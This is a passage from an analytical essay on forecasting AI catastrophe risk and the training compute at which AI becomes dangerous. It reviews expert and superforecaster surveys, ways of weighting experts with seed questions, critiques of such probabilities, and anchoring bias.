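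The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round of its LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both estimated that such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

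Another question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. This definition is close to the XPT's, but the experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

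| Experts' median for a catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Faster progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. It also raises AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century, which the median expert put at about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

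The institute's summary gives no superforecaster medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed. The XPT's experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, which is more than the LEAP experts gave even when they did assume it. In the slow scenario, the LEAP experts gave 2%, almost the same as the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022.

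In 2026, experts and superforecasters agreed that AI will probably cause a serious disaster by 2050. They also expected artificial general intelligence at similar dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it arrives this century. Both groups saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

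The available figures show no such agreement on whether AI will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, this century. Different definitions can make the disagreement look larger or smaller than it is. The 272-expert Delphi study's 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities is close to the concerned group's 20%, but the study's definition of catastrophe included far less severe harm.

### Base rates and causal arguments

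One explanation for the gap is that the sceptics compare AI with earlier technologies, while the concerned group compares it with a new species. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived, as when humans spread and large mammals disappeared from most continents.

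The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, in which small disagreements compound. Hadshar cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for 2070, which multiplies the probabilities that advanced AI systems will be feasible (65%), that people will have strong incentives to use them (80%), that systems which don't seek power will be much harder to build than attractive ones that do (40%), and that some systems will then do great damage by seeking power (65%). The product is about 14%. Without rejecting any step, a sceptic who halved every figure would get 0.8%.

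Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project disagreed about what this difference shows. One thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned group may need long arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a warning sign. A third noted that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out that group's first point, that survival "requires many things to go right". On that view, the sceptics are the ones who depend on a series of favourable events.

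This explanation fits what the participants wrote, but it needs testing on other subjects. If the concerned participants also trusted long arguments about trade or epidemics, the difference would be in general method; otherwise it would be specific to AI. There is related evidence from the XPT, where Karger says people's estimates of different risks were correlated, perhaps because some people think the world is fragile and others think it is resilient.

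### Who counts as an expert

The gap might instead come from how organisers find experts. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, know the organisers and volunteer for a long tournament. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers deliberately chose experts who were concerned about AI.

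The LEAP results support this explanation. Its panel of more than 300 experts probably depends less on one community, and its estimates are lower. But the two studies are four years apart, and LEAP's questions assumed particular rates of progress, so the difference may have other causes.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people with strong views on AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. Their own forecasts were extreme for distant dates but not for near ones. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to get embarrassing feedback. However, someone without any bias who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

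Selection also affects the superforecasters, because people who expect little change often do well on the questions used to identify them. Hadshar adds that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent much time discussing forecasts with one another. Their 88 answers may therefore be less independent than they appear.

Selection can explain why two panels differ, but it can't show which one is right, since an expert may have joined a worried community after examining the evidence and finding it convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-term questions, so the early results don't show which is right either.

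### When advanced AI arrives

Superforecasters might have given low estimates in 2022 because they expected advanced AI to come late or not at all. A survey after the XPT asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070.

| Median probability of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
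| By 2100, if general AI exists by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if general AI exists by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2 |

The first row differs from the earlier table because it covers only people who answered the later survey. The arrival date seems to explain a small part of the gap, and the speed of events after arrival more of it. When the forecast period was extended by a century, the superforecasters tripled their estimate, while the experts hardly changed theirs.

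This evidence is weaker because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and did not specify that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%. The apparent rise in their estimate from 0.225% to 1% may therefore reflect the wider question rather than the assumption about general AI.

The later studies make it clearer that different dates for human-level AI can explain little of the remaining disagreement about catastrophe. In 2023 the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same chance of AI surpassing people in most fields by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. In 2026 the dates at which experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected general AI were within three years of each other. Disagreement about when AI will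 become more powerful than humanity could explain more, because the sceptics and the concerned group placed that date four centuries apart.

### How society responds

The groups may also agree about what AI could do but differ about whether people would prevent the harm. In the XPT, the less worried teams argued that governments would regulate AI successfully and that nobody would hand critical systems to something so risky. They also expected AI to help with safety research. The more worried teams thought that companies would hand control to AI because it was efficient, and that safety work was falling behind.

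The concerned participants who became less worried after GPT-4 show that expectations about society can change an estimate without new evidence about the technology. The LEAP forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

The groups agreed on a 50% chance of a government restriction by 2030, which suggests they don't differ much about whether governments will act. But their forecasts don't show whether they expected the action to be sufficient or in time. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. A participant could have foreseen such a measure and still have thought it would come too late.

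A direct test would be to ask both groups for the probability of catastrophe under the same laws and safeguards. If the gap shrank, different expectations about laws and safeguards would explain part of it. If it stayed the same, the cause would have to be something else, such as disagreement about how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, a difficulty the less worried XPT teams stressed.

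### From catastrophe to danger-onset compute

A person can give a low probability of catastrophe because she thinks the danger begins at a very large amount of compute, or because she thinks no amount suffices. She can also expect training runs to stop growing, or trust the safeguards around a dangerous model. Her danger-onset distribution reflects only her views about the compute required, including whether any amount is enough. If catastrophe requires a dangerous model, then

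P(catastrophe) = P(someone trains a dangerous model) × P(catastrophe, given such a model)

Suppose Clara and David both see a 20% chance that no amount of compute would be enough to train a dangerous model with the methods of January 2027. Otherwise, both use a normal curve for the exponent of the required FLOP, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Both also expect the largest training run this century to be equivalent to 10^29.5 FLOP with 2027 methods. That is one standard deviation above the mean, so both put the probability of a dangerous model this century at 0.8 × 84%, or 67%.

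Clara thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer's safeguards will fail and, if they do, a 50% chance that nobody will contain the damage. David puts these chances at 15% and 10%.

| | Dangerous model | Catastrophe, given such a model | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 67% | 30% | 20% |
| David | 67% | 1.5% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters differ twentyfold in the probability they give to AI catastrophe, but they give the same probability distribution for the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous. A government that accepts a 10% chance that a training run at the compute limit would produce a dangerous model would therefore set the same limit using either group's distribution, about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

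Their disagreement matters again if the government defines acceptable risk in terms of catastrophe. Suppose it accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, everyone obeys the limit and algorithms stop improving. On Clara's estimates, the chance of a dangerous model must stay below 0.33% (0.1% ÷ 30%), which requires a limit of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. David's estimates allow a chance of 6.7% and a limit of 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 76 times as high. The organisers should therefore report the onset distribution separately from the experts' trust in safeguards, so that negotiators can see which one causes a difference in the limit.

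The crux about METR helps to separate, roughly, disagreement about when dangerous abilities will appear from disagreement about what happens afterwards. The sceptics gave such a finding a 1% chance by 2030, which suggests that they expected models of the next few years to lack these abilities. That is partly a view about danger-onset compute. If the finding came, they would still put catastrophe at only 1%. The concerned group would then put it at 20% or more, because the absence of a finding would lower their estimate and the two possibilities must average out to their overall estimate. At least a twentyfold gap would therefore remain after both sides had accepted that the dangerous abilities existed. For these 22 people, much of the disagreement seems to concern what happens after a dangerous model exists. The estimate is rough because it combines group medians, and because a model that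 can copy itself may still be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Two people can also agree on the probability of catastrophe but disagree about how much compute would make a model dangerous. Suppose Elena sees a 50% chance that somebody will train a dangerous model this century and a 2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Farid puts these probabilities at 2% and 50%, so both put the probability of catastrophe at 1%. Suppose also that they expect the same largest run as Clara and David, use normal curves with the same standard deviation of 1.5, and assume that some amount of compute would suffice. Elena's 10% quantile is then 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP and Farid's is 4.6 × 10^30. An organiser who balanced a panel by recruiting equal numbers of people with high and low estimates of catastrophe would treat Elena and Farid as interchangeable, although their 10% quantiles differ by a factor of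 about 1,200.

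## Setting weights when the question has no resolved history

An organiser who wants to weight experts on danger-onset compute by their seed scores, as the analysts did for ice sheets, has to accept four premises:

1. Skill is stable, so experts who do well on one set of seeds will do well on others.
2. The seeds require the same knowledge as the target.
3. The experts don't already know the answers to the seeds.
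4. Experts' errors on the target resemble their errors on the seeds.

Forecasts of AI progress since 2022 provide some evidence on all four.

### Whether skill lasts

Good forecasters remain good when predicting at least several months ahead. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Evidence about longer periods is scarce. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a single study of forecasts over 25 years. Seed questions can't provide that evidence because they have to resolve within months to be useful.

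The XPT allows a more direct test because the same people forecast both AI progress over a few years and catastrophe over a century. The table shows the average probability they gave in 2022 to each of four AI results that later occurred. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
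| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most accurate group of participants outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

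Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was not clearly more accurate than extending the current trend.

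Organisers should therefore enter the trend line as an extra "expert" in any seed test. If nobody beats it, the highest weights will go mainly to people who stayed close to the trend. Doing so may not help much in estimating the compute at which AI becomes dangerous, because nobody knows where on the trend the danger begins.

### Accurate forecasters at both extremes

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero.

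A short formula shows what this means for weighting:

weighted average = simple average + r × V × S

Weighting the experts shifts their pooled estimate by r × V × S, where r is the correlation between the experts' weights and their estimates, V is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and S is the standard deviation of the estimates. If a panel's estimates of catastrophe average 6%, S is 8 percentage points and V is 1, the weights raise the pooled estimate to 10% when r is 0.5, but only to 6.4% when r is 0.05. With correlations like those in the XPT, weighting people by short-run accuracy would barely move the pooled risk estimate.

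This holds when the weights vary moderately, but Cooke's method often gives almost all the weight to one or two experts, which can shift the estimate a lot. If experts' accuracy is unrelated to their risk estimates, the direction of that shift is random.

A near-zero correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates doesn't show that short-run skill is useless in the long run. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. Two accurate forecasters say 4% and 6%, and two inaccurate ones say 1% and 9%. Both pairs average 5%, so accuracy has no correlation with the estimates, even though the accurate forecasters are each off by one percentage point and the inaccurate ones by four. To learn whether skill carries over, researchers would need to know how far each person's long-run estimate is from the truth, which nobody knows for risks in 2100.

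The test was also fairly weak because, with at most 169 participants, it would have missed a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time. The next group of questions, due in 2030, will add some evidence about forecasts over eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

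A second survey supports the same conclusion. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Some expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others expected this later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on benchmark scores. Weighting respondents by that accuracy would hardly have changed their combined forecast of when such machines will arrive.

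### From benchmarks to the real world

The survey also shows that accuracy on one kind of AI question is a poor predictor of accuracy on another. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

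Calibration varied in the same way. The 80% intervals that some respondents gave contained the true value 81% of the time on average across the five benchmark questions, but only 58% of the time on revenue. An organiser who had tested these people only on benchmarks would have called them well calibrated and then trusted their revenue intervals, which were much too narrow.

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model, came third of the 421. She wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and had "completely bombed" the revenue question. She suspects the survey's starting figure for revenue was too low, which would explain part of the error.

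Danger-onset compute has elements of both kinds of question. A model's test scores are part of the evidence, but whether it can replace a company's research staff is a question about the real world, so some seed questions should be about practical results. There is also limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, distant dates or unprecedented events, as *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes.

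### Insiders and shared mistakes

Some experts on a good panel will work for AI companies, and they may already know the answers to seed questions meant to test their judgment. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In the middle of that period, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. An OpenAI employee who answered in early December could have known this result and earned a high score through inside access alone. Such access may well help her with the target question too, but her seed score doesn't measure how well she judges what she can't look up.

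Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting all answers on the same day and asking experts to mark the seeds on which they have private information. Organisers can then leave those answers out of the scores, though they have to trust the experts to mark them honestly.

Errors that experts share are harder to deal with. If every forecaster underestimates AI for the same reason, as some researchers think happened between 2022 and 2026, many seeds provide little more information than one. For n seeds whose errors all have a correlation r with one another,

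effective number of seeds = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Fifteen seeds with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones.

The XPT's four AI results show how much correlation between results can affect the weights. Suppose one forecaster had given the experts' four probabilities and another the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the first forecaster by about 65 to 1, leaving the second with almost no weight. If a single cause, such as faster progress than people expected, produced all four, they count as roughly one result, and the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

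Shared errors can also bias the final estimate in one direction. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress will probably set danger-onset compute too high, and a limit based on their answers would be too permissive. Performance weights can favour the experts who made this mistake least, but can't correct it if everyone made it. The weights may also overcorrect. Some researchers who attribute the recent run of surprises to a single shared mistake expect the run to end. If it does, experts who did well in those years may do worse in the next few.

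### Candidates for seed questions

Organisers could ask how much compute went into an existing model before its developer publishes the figure, but this is only worth doing if the developer has promised to publish the number of parameters and training tokens. Otherwise the developer may never publish the figure, and outside estimates are too imprecise for scoring. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by about a third of an order of magnitude on average. If an expert's median and 5% quantile are half an order of magnitude apart, an error of that size can easily put the estimate on the wrong side of one of them. Such questions also mostly test knowledge of a company's budget.

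Questions about benchmark scores at a stated amount of compute are much closer to the target question, since the expert has to reason from compute to capability. The main obstacle is that developers of the leading closed models don't publish their compute.

The scores can also mislead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the miss looks large but amounts to about three problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast corresponds to about two. The four previous leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

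Other benchmarks change while forecasters are waiting for the result. OSWorld's developers altered most of the tasks in this test of computer use in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. Testers can also report different scores for the same model. OpenAI's own test of o3 on FrontierMath gave about 25%, while Epoch AI's highest figure was 18.7%. Experts can be given wrong information as well. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) acknowledges that the survey gave 35% as the best score on the hacking test Cybench when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

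Questions about the size of future training runs have a different weakness, because an expert can forecast them well without knowing anything about what the models will be able to do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, argue that compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. Some of these questions also take too long to resolve. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) closed to forecasters in March 2025 and won't resolve until the end of 2030. One or two questions that resolve sooner would still be useful for testing whether experts can judge uncertainty that covers several orders of magnitude.

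The AI Futures Project's survey *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is a ready-made source of seed questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Cotra posed the question most like the target, and gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. No company will run this experiment, so the question can't serve as a seed.

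### Declared capability levels

AI companies have begun to announce when their models reach dangerous levels of capability, and these announcements are the closest thing to a resolved history for the target question. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, which is above High. Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

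These announcements would give rough bounds on danger-onset compute if the companies had also published each model's training compute. A model that has the capability would give an upper bound, and a model that lacks it would give a less reliable lower bound. Without the training compute, the announcements give dates and levels but not the compute figure that a treaty needs.

Companies also make some announcements as a precaution. OpenAI applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex without establishing that the model was that capable, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. A company makes such a decision when it is no longer confident that its model is safe, which may be well before the model is dangerous.

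The companies judge themselves, and they have reasons to err in both directions. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risk levels, because they would bring more scrutiny. A company might also exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers and investors. An expert who forecasts an announcement therefore has to predict the company's behaviour as well as the model's capability:

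P(announcement) = P(capable) × P(announcement, if capable) + P(not capable) × P(announcement, if not capable)

Suppose one expert thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has the capability. If it does, the expert expects a 90% chance that the company will announce the capability, and if it doesn't, a 30% chance that the company will announce it anyway as a precaution. Another expert thinks there is a 72% chance that the model has the capability and a 75% chance that the company will announce it if so, but expects no precautionary announcement. Both should forecast the announcement at 54%, so they would get the same seed score even though they disagree widely about the capability that the seed is meant to test.

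The AI Digest survey included such questions, with poor results. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas during 2025. In April, OpenAI replaced its framework, stopped tracking persuasion and changed how it tracked chemical and biological risks. The AI Digest announced that the questions on both areas would resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI later counted the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a "yes", to which the median forecaster had given a 30% chance. The two accounts also give different starting ratings for OpenAI's o1-preview. The AI Digest describes it as Low on these risks and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's table has the levels the other way round.

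Declared levels therefore belong in the evidence dossier, where experts can discuss what they mean, and not among the scored seeds.

### Three seeds with answer keys

The following questions avoid most of these problems. They assume that the experts answer in January 2027.

> **Seed 1.** An institute has trained a series of language models with one recipe, starting at 10^21 FLOP and doubling the training compute each time. The dossier describes the recipe and gives the first four models' scores on 500 unpublished programming tasks. At what training compute does the recipe reach a score of 50%? **Answer key.** The institute plots scores against compute on a log scale and draws a straight line from the last model below 50% to the first one above it. The answer is the compute at which the line crosses 50%. The institute seals it before the experts respond.

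> **Seed 2.** At noon UTC on 30 June 2027, how many models will Epoch AI's public database list with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP?
>
> **Answer key.** Two organisers download the database at that time and count the entries. Models without an estimate don't count, and later corrections don't change the answer.

> **Seed 3.** What is the smallest training compute, in FLOP, of any model whose parameters are public by 31 May 2027 and that solves at least half of a fixed set of 200 hacking tasks? To determine the answer, a named institute gives every candidate model the same tools and one attempt per task. Training compute is 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens, according to the developer's documentation. Models without this documentation don't count.

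The first seed question has the same form as the target question, because experts look at smaller models and estimate the compute at which a capability appears. Training a series of eight models, the largest with 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP, would take about six days on 1,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed. The institute must not tell the experts how many models it trained, because they could use that number to work out an upper limit for the answer.

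The second seed gives insiders only a small advantage, since an engineer who knows the size of her own company's model can't be sure that Epoch AI will list it. For the third seed, the organisers should choose tasks that at least one public model has already passed, so that an answer exists. The answer key for this seed leaves out the compute of any larger model that helped to train the winning model, because developers rarely document it. The target question includes that compute, so the third seed resembles it less closely than it appears to.

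Fifteen questions of these kinds would meet Hanea and Nane's recommended minimum. The organisers should vary the recipes, tasks and developers so that a single surprise doesn't decide most of the answers. Even then, the seeds concern models thousands of times smaller than the ones in question, or capabilities far short of replacing a research staff.

### If the seeds are not good enough

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. The XPT supports this, because its aggregated forecasts were much better than individual ones and no group was clearly more accurate than the others. Selecting experts by test performance can help when their skill differs widely and the test resembles the task. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. The ten best systems together scored 0.26 points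 per question below the professionals, while all 274 systems together scored 12.08 points below. But the questions were short-range, and the 274 systems varied widely in quality. A panel of sixteen carefully chosen experts probably includes fewer people whose forecasts would make the average worse.

Weighting experts by the quality of their reasoning seems attractive when nobody can check the answer, and the impartial observer in a SHELF workshop does something similar. In the AI Digest survey, reading the explanations revealed mistakes. Some people forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8 on an AI research test, apparently without considering that there was a maximum. Several who gave low forecasts for the test explained little, and one described their forecast as a naive guess.

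But good reasons don't guarantee good forecasts. Epoch AI's reviewer judged that the arguments for rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, were broadly right, yet the best score was 81%, not the predicted 88%. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to exceed 50% by the end of the year, and a detailed argument about the difficulty of the problems made 75% seem reasonable to him. The result was 40.7%. Judges also tend to prefer reasoning that leads to their own conclusion. It is safer to use the explanations to find misread questions and arithmetical errors, and let the experts correct those, than to base weights on the explanations.

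The organisers can also publish several weightings side by side. Take the two camps from the discussion of pooling, one centred on 10^26.5 FLOP and the other on 10^30, and suppose that five weightings give the low camp these shares of a linear pool:

| Weighting | Low camp's share | 10% quantile (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on benchmark seeds | 60% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
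| Equal weights | 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Quality of reasoning | 40% | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^28 |
| Scores on hardware seeds | 20% | 2.8 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^29 |
| Nearly all weight on one member of the high camp | 5% | 3.8 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^29 |

Across the first four rows, the median changes more than 300-fold, but the 10% quantile changes less than threefold. A government that accepts a 10% risk could therefore ignore most of the argument about weights. Its limit jumps in the last row because the low camp's share has fallen below 10%. Such a government mainly needs to decide whether the low camp deserves more than about a tenth of the total weight, which is much easier to debate than each expert's exact weight.

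### The case against using such probabilities at all

Every weighting assumes that the experts' probabilities are worth combining. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted in October 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is false for estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They write that when a government restricts people's freedom, it owes them a justification that doesn't rest on controversial beliefs which reasonable people can reject. Such a justification matters most when the restrictions burden particular groups, such as companies that would have to stop releasing open models.

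Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases. Insurers can do this for car accidents, and even Greece's possible exit from the euro could be compared with failed negotiations or countries leaving other agreements. For extinction through AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths. They reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

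The second way is to deduce the probability from a theory, as astronomers can partly do for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and the two warn policymakers that figures based on it do not come from a validated model or method. They object only to using these particular probabilities in public policy, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey.

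The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She contrasts a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of a catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 with the much lower figures from the XPT.

Widely different estimates can still support the same decision. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey in which a quarter of AI researchers put the probability of extinction or a similar loss of power at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. A reader commented that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because both are far too high. This is a good answer to Véliz on whether to act at all, but it is less helpful for choosing a compute limit, because experts who answer 10^26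 and 10^30 FLOP recommend very different treaties.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of justification also applies to governments that do nothing. A state that permits a training run exposes everyone to its consequences, based on the controversial belief that the run is safe. Defenders of their position can reply that people in a free society need no permission unless someone shows that they will cause harm. That is the rule for most products, but drug makers must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The dispute is then about which rule should apply to very large training runs, and better forecasting will not settle it.

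Sarma and colleagues concede that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, and that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions. But defence planners prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are, and Sarma and colleagues would use AI forecasts in the same way, to build scenarios and choose the signs that should trigger a change of plan. A government could draft a stricter limit in advance and adopt it when AI systems complete software projects that take people several weeks. It would still need to estimate how strict the limit should be.

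Danger-onset compute also has more similar past cases than extinction does. Developers have reached many lesser capabilities, and the training compute for some of them is public. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project Philip Tetlock is working on that applies a similar idea to harm. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of different sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses can be observed and may contain information about the larger ones. Organisers could likewise ask experts for the onset compute of a series of capabilities, from ones that models are about to reach up to replacing a research staff. They could check the first answers within a year or two.

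This narrows the gap that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but the step from the last observed capability to the dangerous one still depends on judgment. The political scientist's essay *We're all going to die?* accepts numbers for such judgments as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence, not odds like those of a lottery. Performance weights make this harder to remember because the seed scores behind them are real measurements. If organisers publish a performance-weighted estimate, they should state beside it that no expert has been scored on the target, and print the equal-weight estimate in the same type size.

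## Anchoring on the size of current models

Weighting experts' estimates cannot correct an error that every expert shares, and the size of current models is a likely source of one. Anyone qualified to estimate the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous knows roughly how large those models are, so every expert has that figure in mind before the first question. Anchoring occurs when a number someone has in mind influences their estimate more than it should as evidence. The size of current models is also relevant evidence, so organisers have to work out how much it should influence the estimates before they can call any further influence a bias.

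### The evidence for anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment on anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations member countries that are African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

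A common measure of the pull is

anchoring index = (median of high-anchor group − median of low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' medians divided by the difference between their anchors. It is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the medians were as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the medians differed by 20 and the anchors by 55, so the index is 0.36. For training compute, the analyst should calculate the index from the exponents. Suppose one group first considers 10^25 FLOP and gives a median of 10^27, while another first considers 10^29 and gives a median of 10^28. The index is 0.25, and the choice of anchor has changed the answer tenfold.

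People also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards too little. An expert who starts from the training compute of today's largest model and multiplies by ten until the result feels large enough could make the same mistake.

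The anchoring effect replicates well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the test with four questions, such as the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest, and found the effect for every question in all 36 samples. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original study. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after correcting for unpublished failures. However, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) report in *Anchoring in Economics* that later studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell something found weaker and less consistent effects than the early ones.

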